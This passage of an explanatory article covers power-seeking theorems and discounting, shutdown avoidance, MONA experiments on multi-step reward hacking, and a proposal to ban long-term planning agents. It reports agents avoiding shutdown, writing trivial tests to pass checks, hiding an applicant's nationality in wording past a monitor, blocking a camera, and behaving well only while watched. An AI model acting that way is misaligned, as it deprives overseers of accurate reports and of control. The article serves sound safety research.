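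If the supervisors add a penalty of 60 for tampering, the agent does better by leaving the switch alone as long as its discount factor γ is below about 0.992. A penalty that deters one agent may therefore be too small to deter another with a higher γ.

### A hub with three exits

An agent's designer may not know exactly what goal the agent will end up with. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether some actions are optimal for most goals.

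A small example shows how the answer can depend on γ. An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that pays r₀ at every step for ever. The other leads to a hub that pays 0 once and then lets the agent pick one of three states, which pay r₁, r₂ or r₃ for ever. If M is the largest of those three rewards, the two actions are worth

$$\frac{r_0}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

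so the hub is better if γM > r₀. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal might treat the four rewards as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that r₀ is below γM is then γM itself, and M averages 3/4, so the hub is better with probability 0.75γ. That is 37.5% at γ = 0.5 and about 74% at γ = 0.99. The hub is the likelier choice only if γ is above 2/3.

If opening up n options takes d steps without reward, the condition becomes γ^d × n/(n+1) > 1/2. The table gives the smallest γ at which opening up the options is the better choice for most reward draws.

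| Steps without reward | 3 options | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.550 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

An agent's reason to acquire resources depends much more on how long acquiring them takes than on how many options they provide. An agent with γ = 0.9 has little reason to spend 100 steps acquiring resources, however many things it could do with them afterwards.

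The threshold exists only because the agent uses a step on the hub and gets no reward for it. If the hub gave a random reward between 0 and 1 as well, it would be the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is above one half for every γ greater than zero.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as the best return the agent could get from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They leave out the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

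$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

In the example, the hub has a POWER of 0.75 and the single state has a POWER of 0.5 at every γ. An agent that enters the hub is therefore seeking power in this sense, although at γ = 0.5 entering the hub is a mistake for most reward draws.

Even at γ = 1, gaining POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The state with more POWER gives access to an additional outcome, but that outcome isn't the best one under most of those reward functions.

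The theorems don't depend on uniform random rewards. They apply to any reward function and concern how many ways of reassigning its rewards to different states favour each action. Suppose the four lasting rewards in the hub example are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the hub still pays 0. With γ near 1, the hub loses only if the reward of 1 falls on the single state, which happens in a quarter of the reassignments. At γ = 0.8, it also loses if 0.9 falls there, because 0.8 × 1 is less than 0.9, so each action is better in half of the reassignments.

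An early version of the theory applied only to agents that don't discount the future, as *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains. The published version covers more cases, though its conditions differ with γ:

| Claim | Discount factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An action tends to be optimal if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the alternative's | Any | Proved |
| Policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in larger sets of lasting outcomes, and so to avoid shutdown | 1 | Proved |
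| An action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 also does so at slightly lower values | Close to 1 | Proved |
| Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense | Close to 1 | Conjecture |

The result for every γ requires a symmetry that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The hub example lacks this symmetry because the agent reaches the hub's exits one step later than the single state, and no relabelling can remove that delay. The result for γ = 1 still applies to the example because one step without reward does not change the long-run average reward.

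That result also applies to many environments in which an agent can die or be shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single permanent "game over" screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems vary γ but assume perfect planning at each value. Trained agents are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and most real tasks hide part of the state. Even with γ = 0.99, an agent that searches only one step ahead and has no value estimate for the states it reaches would never enter the hub.

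*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing a parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a toy decision-maker whose parameter is a number from 1 to 6 picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It optimises nothing, yet five of its six settings lead to B. In general, most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead to the larger set of outcomes. The result doesn't cover a decision-maker that picks A whatever its parameter is.

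*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that acquires a goal in training and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Many goals fit its training rewards equally well and differ only in how they rate states it never visited. Suppose one of these goals gives shutdown a high reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent can revisit leaves the training rewards unchanged, but the agent now prefers to avoid shutdown because it can collect the high reward repeatedly.

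This argument holds only if the discount factor is high enough. If shutdown gives a single reward immediately, while staying on gives the same reward every five steps, starting in five steps, then staying on is better only if γ is above about 0.871.

Both replies still count possible goals, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such counts are little evidence of what an agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it stay on. Designers also don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that create no bad incentives.

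Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the world is divided into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. In the hub example, replacing the single state with ten states that have their own random rewards cuts the hub's chance from 0.75γ to about 0.23γ¹⁰. If a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally, the chance returns to 0.75γ, but the result then depends on the agent's values as well as the number of states.

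The objection is a sound reason not to use the theorems to predict a particular agent's behaviour. They are still a useful warning that a designer who knows nothing about how an agent rates shutdown has no grounds for assuming the agent will accept it. The theorems don't establish how closely the goals produced by training resemble a random reshuffling, since that depends on the training.

An agent that keeps its options open also won't necessarily seize power over people. Thorstad points out that money would serve most of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent might value power but refuse to cause a catastrophe to get it. He adds that current language models understand instructions well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible,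 it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This refusal is weak evidence about trained behaviour, since an agent that can describe the right action may still learn a different one if training rewards it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves a wide range of goals, but argues that the claim is often little help in predicting behaviour, because many choices don't rank clearly by how much power they bring. The claim is more predictive if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

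### Limiting optimisation to one step

If distant rewards make harmful strategies worthwhile, a developer could train an agent to ignore those rewards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions that its designer wouldn't want.

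At each step, training considers only two quantities:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The environment gives the immediate reward r^I for an action. The approval r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training doesn't pass any reward from later steps back to earlier ones, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

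Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified diagram of cause and effect, that such an agent has no incentive at any step to control later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. They then compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

| Environment | Multi-step hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but trivial tests that any program can pass | High measured score, poor programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
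| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording | Score higher than is possible without knowing the nationality | About the best score possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learns to block the camera | Pushes in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and each task had only two steps. In the loan task, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and it matched the sign of their cash flow in 70% of cases. The ordinarily trained agent described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, but the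 MONA agent's didn't.

Farquhar and colleagues' loan-agent experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps. They present the agent as learning to evade a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but the evidence that pressure from the monitor caused the hiding is weaker. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding such mentions, and the agent still hid the nationality. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it.

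The camera task is a small grid world in which the researchers could vary the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With accurate approval, the agent did the intended task at a horizon of one step but learned to block the camera at longer horizons. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

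As in the delay tests of the previous section, a large enough reward can outweigh a low γ, but it has no effect if it lies beyond a fixed limit on steps. Suppose an agent scores 1 at step 5 if it acts honestly, or 1 at step 12 and again at step 18 if it blocks the camera. Ignoring other penalties, blocking is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.931. If the later rewards were 100 each, blocking would be worthwhile even at γ = 0.6. With a limit of 10 steps, an agent planning from the start would count neither of the later rewards, whatever their size.

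A limit on the agent's horizon is fully reliable only when the horizon is a single step. With a longer horizon, the return inside the window also depends on the agent's later choices, which training has shaped with rewards from beyond that window. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than ordinary optimisation, but they describe its effects as hard to predict.

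### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained ordinarily, because it doesn't maximise the total. If the measured reward is wrong, as in the programming task, this can improve the real result. If the reward is right, the agent loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and a human overseer would probably not have approved it.

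"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which monitoring and correcting bad behaviour seemed sufficient. It proposes the method for much more capable agents, or for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

Developers also have to choose how much a single step includes, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a language-model agent, that might be a few lines of code instead of a whole program.

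Later work hasn't yet shown how much myopic training reduces performance in long, realistic tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among ways to limit optimisation, and says that nobody had tested such methods in frontier systems, with the notable exception of MONA. That test was modest, using a small model on two-step tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the grid world to study learned approval. It explains that MONA needs both a short horizon and approval because an agent with a short horizon can still hack an immediate reward, and an agent that plans over many steps can work to influence its approver.

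### How distant consequences get back in

The approval signal, r^A, can make an agent with a short horizon act as if it had a long one. If r^A equals the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′), then choosing the best single step is the same as maximising the full return. The approval then has the same effect as an accurate leaf value in a one-step search.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this failure in the loan task. To calculate approval, they let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, then scored the result. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model used that information. Hacking returned because the approval depended on the frozen model's later decision.

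They suggest that the overseer should instead predict how useful an action will be, without seeing its outcome. An even safer overseer would approve only steps it could follow up itself, but this would rule out any plan it couldn't carry out. Asking better forecasters is also risky, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it. Even with a good procedure, the agent has an incentive to make its present action look better than it is, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a very powerful agent could exploit the procedure in this way.

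Training can also favour long-term influence without any single agent optimising for it. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they later receive, such as a recommender that changes which users visit. They note that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal a previously hidden incentive.

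Suppose a company trains several recommenders to maximise immediate clicks and keeps the one that gets the most clicks over four weeks. Recommender A gets clicks on 50% of visits every week. Recommender B gets 48% in the first week, but it makes users more responsive, so its rate rises by 2 points each week. A does better at first, but B averages 51% over the four weeks, so the company keeps B. Each recommender was trained with γ = 0, but the selection rewarded an effect that took weeks to appear. A developer who wants a short horizon therefore has to check every process that chooses between agents, including tests used to decide which version to release.

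An agent's goals may also extend beyond the period over which training rewarded it. Language models are pretrained to predict the next token, yet they produce coherent paragraphs, so a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent could pursue a multi-step hack for reasons their training method didn't create, such as a character it acquired elsewhere.

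*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems will probably develop misaligned goals of broad scope. Such a system would behave well during training as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more directly once it detected that training had ended. Training in episodes of 30 steps couldn't distinguish this system from one that cared only about those 30 steps, because both would earn the same rewards. The paper's account is a conjecture about large systems. Researchers have found internal plans in Sokoban and chess networks, which shows that training can produce planning nobody programmed, but the networks use those plans to play the games they were trained on.

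### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers shouldn't build the most capable long-term planning agents. They think a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, they argue, because an agent able to recognise a test could behave well until the test was over.

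"Regulating advanced artificial agents" concludes that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. Unlike most safety rules, the ban would apply even if a developer's agent passed an evaluation.

The theorems above show that, under stated conditions, optimal agents with little or no discounting tend to avoid shutdown, and the experiments show that language models have learned two-step hacks under ordinary training. These results support part of the argument, but neither shows that a capable system would try to escape human control. Someone who accepts Thorstad's objections would say that a ban requires evidence about the goals that training produces, which nobody can get by counting goals. Cohen and colleagues would answer that waiting for such evidence is unsafe if the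 agents that matter most can conceal it.

A ban also has to define what it covers. Search depth and γ are poor criteria, because neither alone determines an agent's foresight, and a rule aimed at γ = 1 would cover most language-model agents, however short their tasks. A rule based on behaviour would need the kind of test that Cohen and colleagues distrust. Controls on resources avoid this problem, since a regulator can measure computing power without knowing an agent's goals, but they would also cover large systems that don't plan far ahead.

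The ban would also rule out planning that people want, such as scheduling power plants or managing a chronic illness over many years. MONA suggests a less restrictive rule, under which developers could build agents for long tasks as long as an overseer's judgement supplied the foresight. The experiments so far are too small to show whether such agents would be capable enough, or whether approval would remain a reliable safeguard against a very capable agent.

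The proposal had received a modest 32 citations in Scopus by July 2026. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, shares the concern about existential risk but would base regulation on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. A regulator can count actions more easily than it can measure foresight, but the number of actions can be a poor guide to how far ahead an agent plans. A long task such as Dreamer 4's in Minecraft doesn't prove long foresight, while an agent could send a single email to influence a decision a year away.
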